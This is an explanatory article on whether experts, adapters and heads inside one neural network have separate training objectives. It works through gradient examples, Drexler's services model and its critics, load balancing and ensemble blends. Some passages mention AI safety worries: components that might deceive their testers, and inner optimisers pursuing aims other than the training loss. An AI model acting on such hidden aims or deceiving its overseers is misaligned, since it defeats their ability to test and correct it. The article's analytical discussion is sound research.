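# Shared and separate training objectives for the experts, adapters and heads of one neural network

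## What it means for part of a network to have its own objective

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Developers build many networks out of recognisable parts. Some parts run only on certain inputs, some serve a single task, and some are added to a finished model. Whether such a part can have its own objective depends on how its developers train it. AI safety researchers care about this because some of them hope to build capable systems from narrow components that people can test one at a time.

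### A small network and how it learns

Suppose a town council builds a network to sort its incoming letters. For each letter, the network predicts which department should handle it and whether it is urgent. Most of the layers serve both tasks, for example by recognising words and phrases. These shared layers form the trunk. Two small output layers, called heads, sit on top of the trunk, one for the department and one for urgency.

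One layer of the trunk is a mixture of experts, with four parallel sub-networks as the experts. For each letter, a small learned component called the router scores the experts, picks the two with the highest scores to run, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores.

A year later, letters in Welsh begin to arrive. The council's engineers do not want to retrain the whole network, so they freeze it (leave its parameters unchanged) and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes the network's behaviour. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. An existing matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million parameters, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 16,000 in total.

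The loss measures the network's error during training. For the head that predicts the department, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct department. A probability of 80 percent gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 10 percent gives a loss of about 2.30. The gradient of the loss is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Backpropagation calculates the gradient by starting at the loss and working back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. A single backward pass calculates the part of the gradient for every parameter that contributed to the output.

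An example with two parts in a row shows what this does. Let the first part multiply its input by *a*, let the second multiply the result by *b*, and let the loss be the squared difference between the output and a target. With an input of 1, *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and a target of 5, the output is 6 and the loss is 1. The gradient for *a* is twice the error times *b*, or 6, and the gradient for *b* is twice the error times *a*, or 4. A step of one hundredth of the gradient moves *a* to 1.94 and *b* to 2.96, and the loss falls to about 0.55. There is no separate target for *a*. Training moves it in whichever direction lowers the loss, given the current value of *b*.

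Every part of a network is in that position when developers train the network on a shared loss, which they compute on the whole network's output and use to train all the parts together. A part's own loss measures only that part's output. Developers can also use several losses at once. If two of them change the same parameters, training on one can worsen the result on the other, which researchers call interference. In the council's network, any interference would probably occur in the trunk, because the department loss and the urgency loss both change its weights.

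### Drexler's services

Much of the discussion about separate objectives goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report proposes comprehensive AI services as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent pursues goals in the world. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include language translation, theorem proving and aircraft design. High-level services employ lower-level ones, so the architecture is, in Drexler's words, "neither atomized nor monolithic". Generality comes from the ability to develop new services as people need them, so no single component has to do everything.

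The safety case depends on the boundaries between components. Developers can test a component, such as a model that predicts what people would approve of, apart from the system that uses it, so they need not wonder whether that system's goals give the component a reason to deceive them. They can also reuse a component that has proved reliable, or have one component criticise another's proposals, which is only worth doing if the critic is independent. Drexler lists several points of control, including the information a component receives, its size, and its loss function. The loss function, which matters most here, gives developers control over a component to the extent that it, and not some other loss elsewhere in the system, shapes what the component learns.

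Drexler also applied the idea within single networks. He describes a Google translation system from 2017 in which a "managerial component", the router, sends fragments of sentences to a few experts out of a pool of thousands. During training the experts came to specialise in particular features of syntax and meaning. He takes this as evidence that a division of labour can emerge even within a task that looks indivisible, and elsewhere he suggests that such experts can be seen as fine-grained services. The comparison is loose, because nobody assigned the experts their specialities, which emerged while the whole system learned to translate. An expert can have a distinct role that nobody trained it for, and in that case it has no separate loss function for a developer to set or inspect.

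### Whether one system should learn everything

One reason to build components with separate objectives is that a single objective may not train very broad capabilities well. In end-to-end training, one loss at the output trains everything between input and output. This had produced striking results in game playing and locomotion by 2019, but Drexler thought it would not scale to very broad capabilities. If a system is supposed to converse, drive a vehicle and do AI research, its tasks link different inputs to different outputs and serve different ends, so there is no single "end to end" to train. It is also unclear what inputs, architecture and objective function would train each task well. Researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. Drexler called it "implausible" that training one system by reinforcement (that is, from reward signals) would be the best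 way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot be done.

Drexler argued that a competence holds up better when it is learned for its own sake. A system that learns about people only from road traffic may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is a common sight on playgrounds. A system that explores theoretical physics might struggle to discover the mathematics it needs, and would do better to call on one that is strong in mathematics. He concluded that narrow components are best trained in depth and across many contexts, and then combined.

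Shah (2019), in a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, summarised the report for other safety researchers and published parts of an email exchange with Drexler in the comments. Shah disagreed with Drexler, arguing that for any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services once there is enough computing power, data and model capacity. He pointed to the large gains in computer vision, language processing and robotics from replacing modular designs with end-to-end learning. He also offered intuitions from human life, such as that academics who work across disciplines carry useful patterns from one field to another, and that people's implicit understanding of one another is far better than psychology's explicit theories. He forecast that services would come first and that integrated systems would gradually replace them.

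Shah and Drexler were partly making claims about different things. Shah claimed an advantage only in performance on the task, and he granted that the structured system would generalise better to unfamiliar inputs. Drexler's claim was about broad sets of tasks. They disagreed about how closely different competences are related. Drexler wrote in the emails that direct links between, for example, organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse, and that this is a fact about the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that it is a fact about human cognitive limits, but said that he did not know how to argue for that. Another commenter proposed training two networks on two unrelated tasks, connecting their internal layers, and seeing how large the connecting weights become, which would at least show whether the link is useful in training.

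Shah's more important argument for safety was that the more tightly developers integrate services, the harder it becomes to say what information a given service lacks, or to notice that something in the system is behaving maliciously. The benefits that Drexler listed would then no longer apply, because too little modularity would be left. They would be lost even if the integrated system were harmless, which Shah treated as a separate question. He thought it reasonable to expect that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans.

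Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected to a different feature of the model, its reliance on modules whose roles and interfaces people specify, or can at least understand. He accepted modularity itself, but expected such modules to lose out to ones whose roles and interfaces training discovers. People are not clever enough, he argued, to work out the best internal structures. His example was writing the critique itself, which required him to keep a whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He could not see how separate services would divide such a task. He also noted that the model needs each service to perform a specific, known task. If any useful computation counted as a service, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the standard ways.

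The brain comparison applies directly to the council's four experts. If training decides what each expert does, an expert is more like a lobe of the brain than a translation service, because the rest of the network depends on what it does but nobody set it a task to check it against. This is true even if Ngo's forecast about competitiveness is wrong.

A later criticism is that the services model left out foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many uses. The report appeared a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. As a hypothetical example, if automating a task from scratch cost 1 trillion dollars, and a general model cost 999 billion to build and 1 billion to adapt to each task, then automating ten tasks would cost 10 trillion dollars from scratch but about 1 trillion with the general model. Many services would therefore be built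 on the same base model, and a fault in it might reappear in all of them.

After GPT-4 was released, Drexler conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models provide translation, summaries, conversation and code from one general technology. He maintained that his broader picture held up, since developers still fine-tune and prompt these general models for focused roles. He had earlier asked which objective function could train such different skills, and predicting the next word has proved a surprisingly good partial answer, at least for tasks that people do in text. Today's services are therefore often variants of one network, and the separation Drexler wanted between systems has become a question about the parts of a model.

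### Services that train each other

A commenter under Shah's post, jvmncs, asked why modular and end-to-end systems should be treated as alternatives, as they have been in the debate so far. For example, a language service might supply its output to text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a machine translation system. Each of these could send its errors back to the language service by backpropagation, and the language service would improve for all of them. The services would then be differentiable with respect to each other, meaning that one could calculate how a small change in one service's parameters alters another's loss. Shah broadly agreed, and said he rarely meant a strict dichotomy. He again worried about opacity, because the shared representation would adapt more and more to the particular services that use it and become harder for people to read.

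jvmncs conjectured from this that a network of services trained end to end is equivalent to some agent that maximises a utility function, which scores how desirable each outcome is, if the network fits the form of a stochastic computation graph. Such a graph is a diagram of linked calculations, some of them random, through which one can estimate gradients. The commenter added that many service networks may not fit this form, for instance when services create other services and attach them to the graph.

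The conjecture is partly true as a description of training. One loss supplies the gradient for every parameter in every service, so no service keeps a training target other than its contribution to that loss. It does not follow that the trained system has a low loss as its goal. Drexler notes that in reinforcement learning, reward shapes behaviour during training but plays no part afterwards, and a trained agent goes on using its skills without receiving any. He also points out that researchers who train one agent on several Atari games cannot simply add up the scores as though they were amounts of a single good. They have to rescale the scores during training so that each game gives a useful learning signal. A number that developers adjust to make learning work is unlikely to be what the agent values.

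Being "equivalent" to some utility maximiser is also compatible with almost any behaviour, harmless or otherwise. An agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for rational choice behaves as if it maximised some utility function, and Drexler notes how easily a system meets those conditions. An agent meets them if it never acts, acts only once, or is indifferent between all outcomes. Any fixed program maximises a function that assigns 1 to the output the program gives and 0 to every other output.

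None of this makes end-to-end training safe. Shah said he would still worry about inner optimisers, which are search processes that arise inside a trained system and may optimise for something other than the loss. That worry also applies to a narrow service with a bounded loss. The loss that trained a part is evidence of what the part learned to do, but it isn't enough to determine what, if anything, the part is trying to achieve. It is safest to use "objective" to mean only the quantity that training is meant to lower.

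A second gap in the argument is that a system can be differentiable throughout and still have more than one loss. In a generative adversarial network, which Drexler mentions as a useful kind of rivalry, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's gradient passes through the discriminator, so the two are fully connected in the sense jvmncs meant. Yet their losses are opposed, and developers update each network using only its own loss. Whether part of a network has its own objective depends on which loss may change which parameters, and developers can choose that separately from how the parts are connected.

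In Drexler's services model, separateness is a matter of degree. His report allows components to be distinct and still deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations. He proposes training them jointly so that the parts that request a service and the parts that provide it represent tasks in compatible ways, and he expects the division of expertise between modules to be soft. In his emails to Shah, he listed joint fine-tuning among the ways to connect systems that often work together. Describing how separate a part is requires more precise terms than "module" or "service".

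### Three tests for a separate objective

Three tests make the idea precise enough to apply to a real network.

- **Own loss.** Developers train the part on a loss that they compute on its output alone.
- **Isolated update.** No other part's loss changes this part's parameters. A shared loss breaks the isolation, because it measures all the parts together.
- **Preserved behaviour.** After the parts are joined, this part still does what its own loss trained it to do.

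An update can be isolated for two reasons. Either the other losses do not depend on the part's parameters, so their gradient for those parameters is zero, or they do depend on them and the developers discard that gradient before taking the step. Freezing a part has the same effect while the part stays frozen. Preserved behaviour is a matter of degree, measured by comparing the part's results on its task before and after the joining. It requires the part to have its own loss, since otherwise there is no trained task to compare against.

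A part of a network can pass some of the tests and fail others, as a relay team illustrates. The team's total time plays the role of a shared loss. Anna's coach times only her 100 metres and ignores everyone else's results, so she has her own loss and an isolated update. But she always starts from blocks in training. On race day she runs the third leg and loses half a second because she has never practised taking the baton on the move. Her behaviour fails to carry over even though nothing about her has changed since her last training session. Ben's coach times his leg as well, but also alters his training whenever the team's total is disappointing. Ben therefore has his own loss without an isolated update, and he may still run his leg as fast as ever on race day.

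An expert receives its input from the router and the earlier layers. Even if its parameters stay the same, it can behave differently when those inputs differ from the ones it was trained on, and its effect on the network can change when later layers use its output in a new way. In a generative adversarial network, only the generator's own loss updates its parameters, but that loss depends on the discriminator's classification as well as the generator's output.

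Researchers have built or measured the following arrangements, and each can be put to all three tests:

- a router and its experts that learn together from one shared loss;
- experts that learn partly from a loss of their own, in proportions that the experimenters vary;
- separate heads on a shared trunk, with a loss for each task;
- networks with a gradient mask, a rule that decides which parameters a given training example may change;
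- adapters that developers train separately on a frozen base model;
- experts that developers train apart and then merge into one network;
- finished models, trained on one loss, in which researchers measure what the individual experts do.

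## What the equations show when one loss trains a router and its experts

In the council's network, as in most mixtures of experts, the router and the experts learn together from a shared loss. Backpropagation gives each part a gradient, and for a mixture of experts these gradients are simple enough to write out in full. From them we can tell, before training the network, whether an expert has its own loss or an isolated update.

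### The gradient for each part

A mixture layer receives an input *x* from the layers below it. In a language model, *x* is a list of numbers that represents one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Let *Eᵢ*(*x*) be the output of a picked expert and *gᵢ* the weight that the router gives it, called its gate. The layer's output is then

*y* = Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*)

The router calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every expert. The softmax function then turns the logits of the picked experts into positive gates that add up to 1. It does this by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

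Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. A small change in the output of expert *i* changes *y* by *gᵢ* times as much, so the gradient for that output is *gᵢ*δ. The chain rule carries this gradient back to the expert's parameters. Because δ is the same for every picked expert, the shared loss pushes all their outputs in the same direction on any one token, and the gates determine only how hard it pushes each one.

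For the router, raising the gate of expert *j* by itself would change the loss at the rate δ·*Eⱼ*, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. But the gates have to add up to 1, so a higher logit for expert *j* takes weight away from the other picked experts. Including that effect, the gradient for the logit is

*gⱼ*(δ·*Eⱼ* − δ·*y*).

The gradient for an expert's router logit depends on the difference between that expert's output and the mixture's output, *y*. Training raises the logit if moving *y* towards the expert's output would lower the loss.

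The layers below the mixture receive the sum of the gradients through all the picked experts. Each expert contributes *gᵢ*δ multiplied by the rate at which its output changes with *x*. The router adds another term, because *x* also affects the gates.

An expert that the router does not pick for a token contributes nothing to *y*, so it receives no gradient from that token. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two experts that would produce identical outputs for a token, with equal gates. The model makes the same prediction whichever expert the router picks, but only the one it picks can learn from the token.

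Over a whole training run, an expert's gradient is an average over the tokens the router sends it, multiplied by the fraction of tokens it receives, as He, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*. An expert that the router picks for one token in a hundred gets about a hundredth of the updates. The experts in a layer therefore train on different data but with the same loss.

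### Two experts and one target

Suppose the layer's output *y* is a single number and the router has picked two experts, which output 1 and 5. Each gate is one half, and the target is 4. The loss is half the squared error, ½(*y* − 4)², so δ is *y* − 4. The mixture outputs 3, so δ is −1 and the loss is 0.5.

Each expert's output receives a gradient of ½ × (−1) = −0.5, so gradient descent raises both outputs. This moves the first expert toward the target, but the second is already too high. If the second expert had its own loss, equal to half its squared error, its gradient would be 5 − 4 = +1 and training would lower its output. The shared loss raises it instead because a higher output from the second expert partly offsets the low output from the first. If the gates stay equal, training stops when the experts output 2 and 6. The mixture then matches the target exactly, but the second expert's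 error has doubled from 1 to 2.

The router learns at the same time. The gradient is ½ × (−1 + 3) = +1 for the first logit and ½ × (−5 + 3) = −1 for the second, so weight shifts to the second expert. If the experts stayed fixed, the router would settle on gates of one quarter and three quarters, where the mixture again outputs 4. Then δ would be zero, so neither expert would receive any further gradient, although neither outputs 4.

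*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses this kind of case in general, with squared error and one target for all the experts. If the experts are fixed, the best possible output is the weighted average of their outputs that is closest to the target. For example, if the target were 6 instead of 4, the router would do best by giving all the weight to the expert that outputs 5. If the experts' outputs can also change freely, the mixture's error shrinks quickly enough that the router stops changing while every expert still has some weight, and training ends once the mixture is right, however wrong the individual experts are.

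In this arrangement, δ comes from the mixture's error, so an expert has neither its own loss nor an isolated update. The test of preserved behaviour therefore does not apply to the expert.

So far the target has applied directly to the mixture's output, but most mixture layers sit in the middle of a deep network, where the target applies only to the network's final output. There, δ is the final error passed back through every later layer. Suppose one later layer doubles the mixture's output and the target for the final output is 4. The experts still output 1 and 5 and the mixture still outputs 3, but the final output is now 6, which is 2 too high. δ is therefore 2 × 2 = +4, each expert receives a gradient of +2, and both outputs go down. Both would have gone up if the later layer's weight were 1 instead of 2, so a change to one weight elsewhere in the network can reverse the direction in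 which both experts learn.

An expert in a middle layer has no fixed target, because the later layers change with every training step, and that changes what counts as a better output from the expert.

### What the router learns about experts it did not pick

The formula for the logits takes the router's choice of experts as given. The router makes that choice by top-*k* selection, which takes the *k* experts with the highest logits. A small change in a logit usually leaves the selection the same but occasionally swaps one expert for another abruptly, so the selection has no useful derivative. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the router's gradient into two terms, one for how the logits affect the weights of the selected experts and one for how they affect the selection. Standard training drops the second term, so the router learns how to weight the experts it selected but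 gets very little information about whether others would have done better.

Some designs apply the softmax to all the experts first and then discard the unpicked ones. The gates of the picked experts then add up to less than 1, and the unpicked experts' logits still receive a gradient. *VER* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2025), a system that gives robots a library of vision experts, derives this gradient as −*p*(δ·*y*), where *p* is the unpicked expert's probability, and the formula does not include that expert's output.

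With a third expert in the example, one that would output exactly 4, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the router picks the first two experts. The mixture outputs 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.4, so δ is −1.6 and the gradient for the third logit is −0.2 × (−1.6 × 2.4), or about +0.77. Training therefore lowers the third expert's logit. The gradient would be the same if that expert output 4,000, because lowering its logit reduces the loss only by giving more weight to the other two.

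Wang and colleagues warn that random differences early in training can therefore leave some experts permanently unused. They begin training with every expert active and gradually reduce the number. Zhao and colleagues instead pick experts at random, with probabilities that depend on the logits, and train the router through those probabilities. Both methods change which experts learn from which tokens, but the experts still share one loss, and the gradient for a picked expert's output is still proportional to the δ it shares with the others.

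### Losses that make the experts compete

The problem of experts compensating for one another is as old as mixtures of experts. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) started from a loss on the blended output, like the one in the example. They observed that each expert then has to cancel the error the others leave, so when one expert changes, the remaining error and the gradients for all the other experts change too. The experts cooperate well, but the system tends to use many of them for every case.

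They proposed two alternatives. In the first, the network chooses one expert at random, using the gates as probabilities, and the loss is the average error that would result. This is the same as a gate-weighted sum of own losses:

Σ *gᵢ* × ½(*Eᵢ* − target)²

The paper leaves out the factor of one half, which only rescales the gradients. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer. In the example, the gradients for the two outputs are ½ × (1 − 4) = −1.5 and ½ × (5 − 4) = +0.5, so training raises the first output and lowers the second.

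The second alternative treats each expert as a source of noisy answers, which follow a bell curve centred on the expert's output. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to the target:

−log Σ *gᵢ* exp(−½(*Eᵢ* − target)²)

The gradient for each output is again the expert's own error multiplied by a weight, but the weight is now the expert's share of the total inside the logarithm. That share is about 0.018 for the first expert, whose error is −3, and about 0.982 for the second, whose error is +1, so the gradients are about −0.05 and +0.98.

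| Loss | First expert (outputs 1) | Second expert (outputs 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss on the mixture | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gate-weighted sum of own losses | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Mixture likelihood | −0.05 | +0.98 |

Training on the gate-weighted sum changes the worse expert most, whereas training on the mixture likelihood changes the better expert most, and the other hardly learns from this example. Jacobs and colleagues preferred the likelihood because this helps the experts divide up the cases early in training.

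In this example, the gate-weighted sum initially gives the router the same gradients as the shared loss, +1 and −1. Under the shared loss, the router stops shifting weight once the second expert has three quarters of it, because the two errors then cancel. Errors cannot cancel under the gate-weighted sum, so the router keeps shifting weight to the second expert for as long as that expert has the smaller error. At the initial weights, the experts' own losses average 2.5 and the mixture's loss is 0.5. The gap of 2 comes entirely from the experts' disagreement.

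Jacobs and colleagues tried the mixture likelihood on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, training on 50 and testing on the other 25. Systems with four or eight very simple experts reached the required error in about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size took 2,200 to 2,400. All classified 90 percent of the test cases correctly. At the start, the gates were equal and every expert moved towards the same compromise. Small differences then grew until some experts specialised in one pair of similar vowels and others in the other pair. In every run, only two or three experts ended with noticeable weight.

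The gate-weighted sum comes much closer to passing the tests. Each term measures one expert's output, so each expert has its own loss, and its parameters appear in no other expert's term. The experts are still partly coupled through the router, because an improvement in one can reduce another's gate. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this changes how strongly an expert learns from a case but cannot reverse the direction of its update. The same is true of the mixture likelihood, although there the weight on an expert's update depends directly on how well the other experts do, and the loss does not split into one part per expert.

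The experts of 1991 were complete networks, each with its own path from the input. In a modern language model, experts sit on top of shared layers, through which they can interfere with each other even when each has its own loss. Suppose *x* is 1, the first expert multiplies it by 1 and the second multiplies it by 5, which gives the outputs in the example. If the gates are fixed and the loss is the gate-weighted sum of the experts' own losses, the gradient with respect to *x* is −1.5 × 1 from the first expert plus 0.5 × 5 from the second, or +1 in total. Training therefore lowers *x*, which moves the second expert's output toward the target and the first expert's output further from it.

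All the experts are also still trained toward the same target. In both alternatives, an expert's gradient is a positive weight multiplied by the difference between its output and the one correct answer. An expert can specialize because its weight is large for some examples and close to zero for others, but it has the same task as the other experts. Drexler's translation and theorem-proving services, by contrast, would each have had a different measure of success. A system by Hampshire and Waibel, which Jacobs and colleagues mention, came closer to Drexler's idea because its designers chose the subtasks in advance and trained each expert separately on one of them.

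### Load balancing as a second objective

Routers often end up sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn more and become more attractive to the router, while the others get little training. The usual remedy is to add a second loss that penalises uneven use, as described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026):

total loss = task loss + λ*n* Σ *fᵢPᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens in a batch that went to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability that the router gave to that expert. λ sets how much weight the loss gives to balance. With four experts used equally, the sum multiplied by *n* is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router sent every token to one expert with near certainty, the result would be close to 4.

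The fraction *fᵢ* comes from counting assignments and has no gradient, so training lowers the balancing loss by changing the probabilities. It reduces the probability of experts that already receive many tokens, whether or not they are good at the task. Suppose the second expert in the example belongs to a layer of four, and the router includes it among its two picks for nearly every token. That expert gets about half of all assignments, twice its even share. The task loss raises its logit because its output is useful for the example token, while the balancing loss lowers it.

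The balancing loss depends on the router's probabilities but not on what the layer's experts output. Its gradient therefore reaches the router and passes down through *x* into all the layers below, unless developers block it. In a model with many mixture layers, the balancing loss from an unbalanced router in layer 10 can change the weights of experts in layer 1. The experts in layer 10 and the layers above receive no gradient from that loss. It affects them only by changing which tokens the router sends to each expert.

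The balancing loss also changes more of the router than the task loss does. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, consider a router that applies the softmax only to the picked experts. For each token, the task loss then changes only those experts' rows of router weights, and it moves each row along the same input direction as the matching expert's weights. They also measured this link in trained models. The balancing loss uses probabilities for all the experts, so every token changes every row. They trained two models of about a billion parameters with different balancing methods, and the rows ended up nearly three times as similar to one another with the balancing loss as without it. The model with the balancing loss also had a penalty on the size of the logits, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of balancing.

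Under the tests, the router has a loss of its own here, since the balancing loss measures only the router's choices and probabilities. It does not have an isolated update, because the task loss changes the same parameters, and the two losses can interfere. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that the weight of such a loss is hard to choose, because the loss has little effect if the weight is too low and harms the main task if it is too high.

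A second loss on the router can also encourage specialisation. VER learns to imitate several existing vision models, and Wang and colleagues add a loss that rewards a predictable connection between each of these models and the experts the router uses for it. This loss also rewards even use of the experts overall. It affects which expert learns what, but the experts' gradients still come from the error in imitating the vision models.

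Developers can avoid the extra gradient. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert an adjustable bias, which the router uses to select experts but not to weight their outputs. After each batch, a rule lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The rule changes no other parameters directly, so only the task loss trains the router's weights, although balancing still changes which tokens each expert learns from.

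### Coupling without shared parameters

Gradient clipping can make two parts of a network affect each other's training even if they share no parameters and each has its own loss. Developers often clip gradients to prevent a single bad batch from causing a huge step. They calculate the length, or norm, of the gradient across the whole network, and if it exceeds a limit they scale the entire gradient down, so a large gradient in one part can shrink the gradient in the other.

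Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and two separate parts have gradients with norms of 3 and 4. The joint norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping multiplies both gradients by 0.2 and leaves norms of 0.6 and 0.8. If the second part had no gradient, clipping would leave the first with a norm of 1. The second part's loss therefore shortens the first part's step by 40 percent, without changing its direction. If the second part's norm jumped to 300 on one batch, clipping would reduce the first part's norm to about 0.01.

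When the two parts' gradients are clipped together, their updates are not strictly isolated, because the second part's loss affects the first part's parameters. This connection is much weaker than a shared loss, which can move an expert's parameters in the wrong direction. Clipping each part separately is an easy way to remove it.

### Algorithmic independence

*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) develops a general way to find connections between updates. The aim is to build agents that can correct one decision without disturbing others that were already right. In the paper's example, customers at a taqueria fall ill from contaminated meat, and the feedback should affect the cook who adds the meat but not the one who heats the tortillas.

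Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length *K* of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Two pieces of data are algorithmically independent if knowing one does not help to give a shorter description of the other. Let *s* be the record of what the agent did, together with its current functions. The gradients *d₁* and *d₂* for two decisions are independent, given *s*, if

*K*(*d₁*, *d₂* | *s*) = *K*(*d₁* | *s*) + *K*(*d₂* | *s*),

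apart from a constant that does not grow with the data. Describing the two gradients together then saves nothing.

No program can calculate *K* in general, so Chang and colleagues replace the definition with a check on the structure of the learning algorithm. They diagram every calculation that leads to the gradients, and the algorithm fails the check if any intermediate quantity feeds into more than one gradient.

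Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, all fail to keep the gradients for different actions separate. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the total used to normalise them enters every action's gradient. A softmax router has the same problem, because the term δ·*y* appears in the gradient for every picked expert's logit. The problem is plainer in experts that learn from a shared loss, since the same δ enters all their gradients.

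Monte Carlo methods evaluate each decision by the total reward that follows it. Because decisions share parts of that total, these methods fail to isolate the error of a single decision. Suppose an agent makes three decisions in a row and has learned to expect a reward of 1 at the end, so it values each decision at 1. If the third decision stops working and the reward drops to 0, a Monte Carlo method compares all three values with 0 and gets an error of −1 for each. It then lowers its estimates of the first two decisions, even though nothing was wrong with them. Methods that add up rewards over several steps have the same weakness.

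One-step temporal-difference learning compares a decision's estimated value with the immediate reward plus the highest value available in the next state. For the first two decisions, the difference is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so their estimates don't change. For the third, it is 0 − 1 = −1, so only that estimate changes. The highest value in the next state is still an intermediate quantity, but two decisions share it only if they lead to the same state. This doesn't happen in a sequence without loops, so Chang and colleagues regard independence as the normal case for this method.

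The result depends on several assumptions:

- The functions for different decisions share no parameters, which rules out the common design in which one network estimates the value of every action.
- They start from independent random values.
- The update rule handles each function separately. Joint clipping would violate this, because the scaling factor depends on all the gradients.
- Any independence comes from the structure of the algorithm and not from a coincidence in the data, an assumption known as faithfulness.

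The mathematics also describes data of increasing length, so it does not measure how independent two particular gradients are in a particular network. It covers only one update at a time. Once the third decision's value has fallen, the second decision may lead to a state with a lower best value, and the second decision's estimate will then fall at the next update. Chang and colleagues accept that the functions become dependent over many updates and expect parts of a system to learn to work together.

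The experiments compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with a one-step method in which each action has its own function that bids for the right to act. After training on a sequence of three decisions, the agents had to learn a new task that differed only in the last decision. The one-step method learned it 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the one-step method, and it temporarily unlearned the earlier decisions. Separate parameters were therefore not enough to match the one-step method. In another experiment, agents learned a second task and then returned to the first. Here the modified PPO recovered about as quickly as the one-step method, which suggests that most of the benefit came from separate parameters. These were tiny artificial tasks, and bidding differs from PPO in more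 ways than the independence of its gradients, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to large models.

In the bidding method, each action's function learns from the error in its own bid, and no other function's error changes its parameters. The whole system still learns to maximise a single total reward, because the designers chose the individual losses for that purpose. A part can therefore have its own loss and be updated in isolation, yet still work towards the same goal as the rest of the system.

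### Many solutions with the same loss

The equations describe the next training step from a network's current parameters, but they do not determine the result of thousands of steps. In the example with two experts, the shared loss is zero if the experts output 2 and 6 with equal gates, if they output 1 and 5 with gates of one quarter and three quarters, or if both output 4. Either expert alone would give the right answer in the last case, but the first two cases require both. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting values, how fast the router learns compared with the experts, and the other training examples.

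Likewise, an expert in a large model may learn a job that people can recognise and test separately, such as handling one language, or it may mostly correct errors in the other experts' outputs. Either can happen with a gradient of *gᵢ*δ at every step, so finding out what an expert has learned takes experiments and measurements on trained networks.

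## Experiments that vary how much each expert learns from its own loss

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task and whose outputs are averaged with equal weight. It is the simplest kind of mixture because it has no router. Every member gives a complete answer, so researchers can calculate each member's own loss as easily as the shared loss and train on any blend of the two.

### Error and diversity

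With squared error, a simple identity connects the two losses:

error of the average = mean individual error − diversity

Diversity is the mean squared distance between the members' outputs and their average. In the earlier example, two experts output 1 and 5 and the target is 4. Their squared errors (without the factor of one half) are 9 and 1, so the mean individual error is 5. Their average output is 3 and each output is 2 away from it, so the diversity is 4. The squared error of the average is (3 − 4)² = 1, which equals the mean individual error minus the diversity (5 − 4).

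The identity follows from the fact that a member's error is its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the target. Squaring that sum and averaging over the members leaves only the two squared terms, because the members' differences from their average add up to zero. The identity also holds with unequal weights, as long as the same weights apply throughout.

Because the identity subtracts diversity, training on a shared loss can push an expert away from the correct answer and towards disagreeing with the others, even though its own loss is lowest at the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 4 and the first expert always outputs 1. If the second outputs 4, the average is 2.5 and its squared error is 2.25. If the second outputs 7, the average is 4 and the error is 0. The mean individual error rises from 4.5 to 9, but diversity rises from 2.25 to 9. The shared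 loss also stays the same when changes in the outputs cancel, for example when one rises by 10 and the other falls by 10.

To study this, researchers train on a blend:

(1 − β) × mean individual error + β × error of the average

By the identity, this equals the mean individual error minus β times the diversity. At β = 0 the experts train independently, and at β = 1 they train end to end. In between, each output's gradient is proportional to (1 − β) times its own error plus β times the error of the average. In the example, the second expert is 1 too high and the average is 1 too low, so the two terms cancel at β = 0.5. Training lowers the second expert's output when β is below 0.5 and raises it when β is above 0.5.

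### Small networks gain and large ones lose

*To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) used this blend to find out when end-to-end training fails. They trained ensembles of image classifiers and averaged the members' logits (raw scores for each class). A version of the identity also holds for these ensembles, with diversity measured as the divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and each member's.

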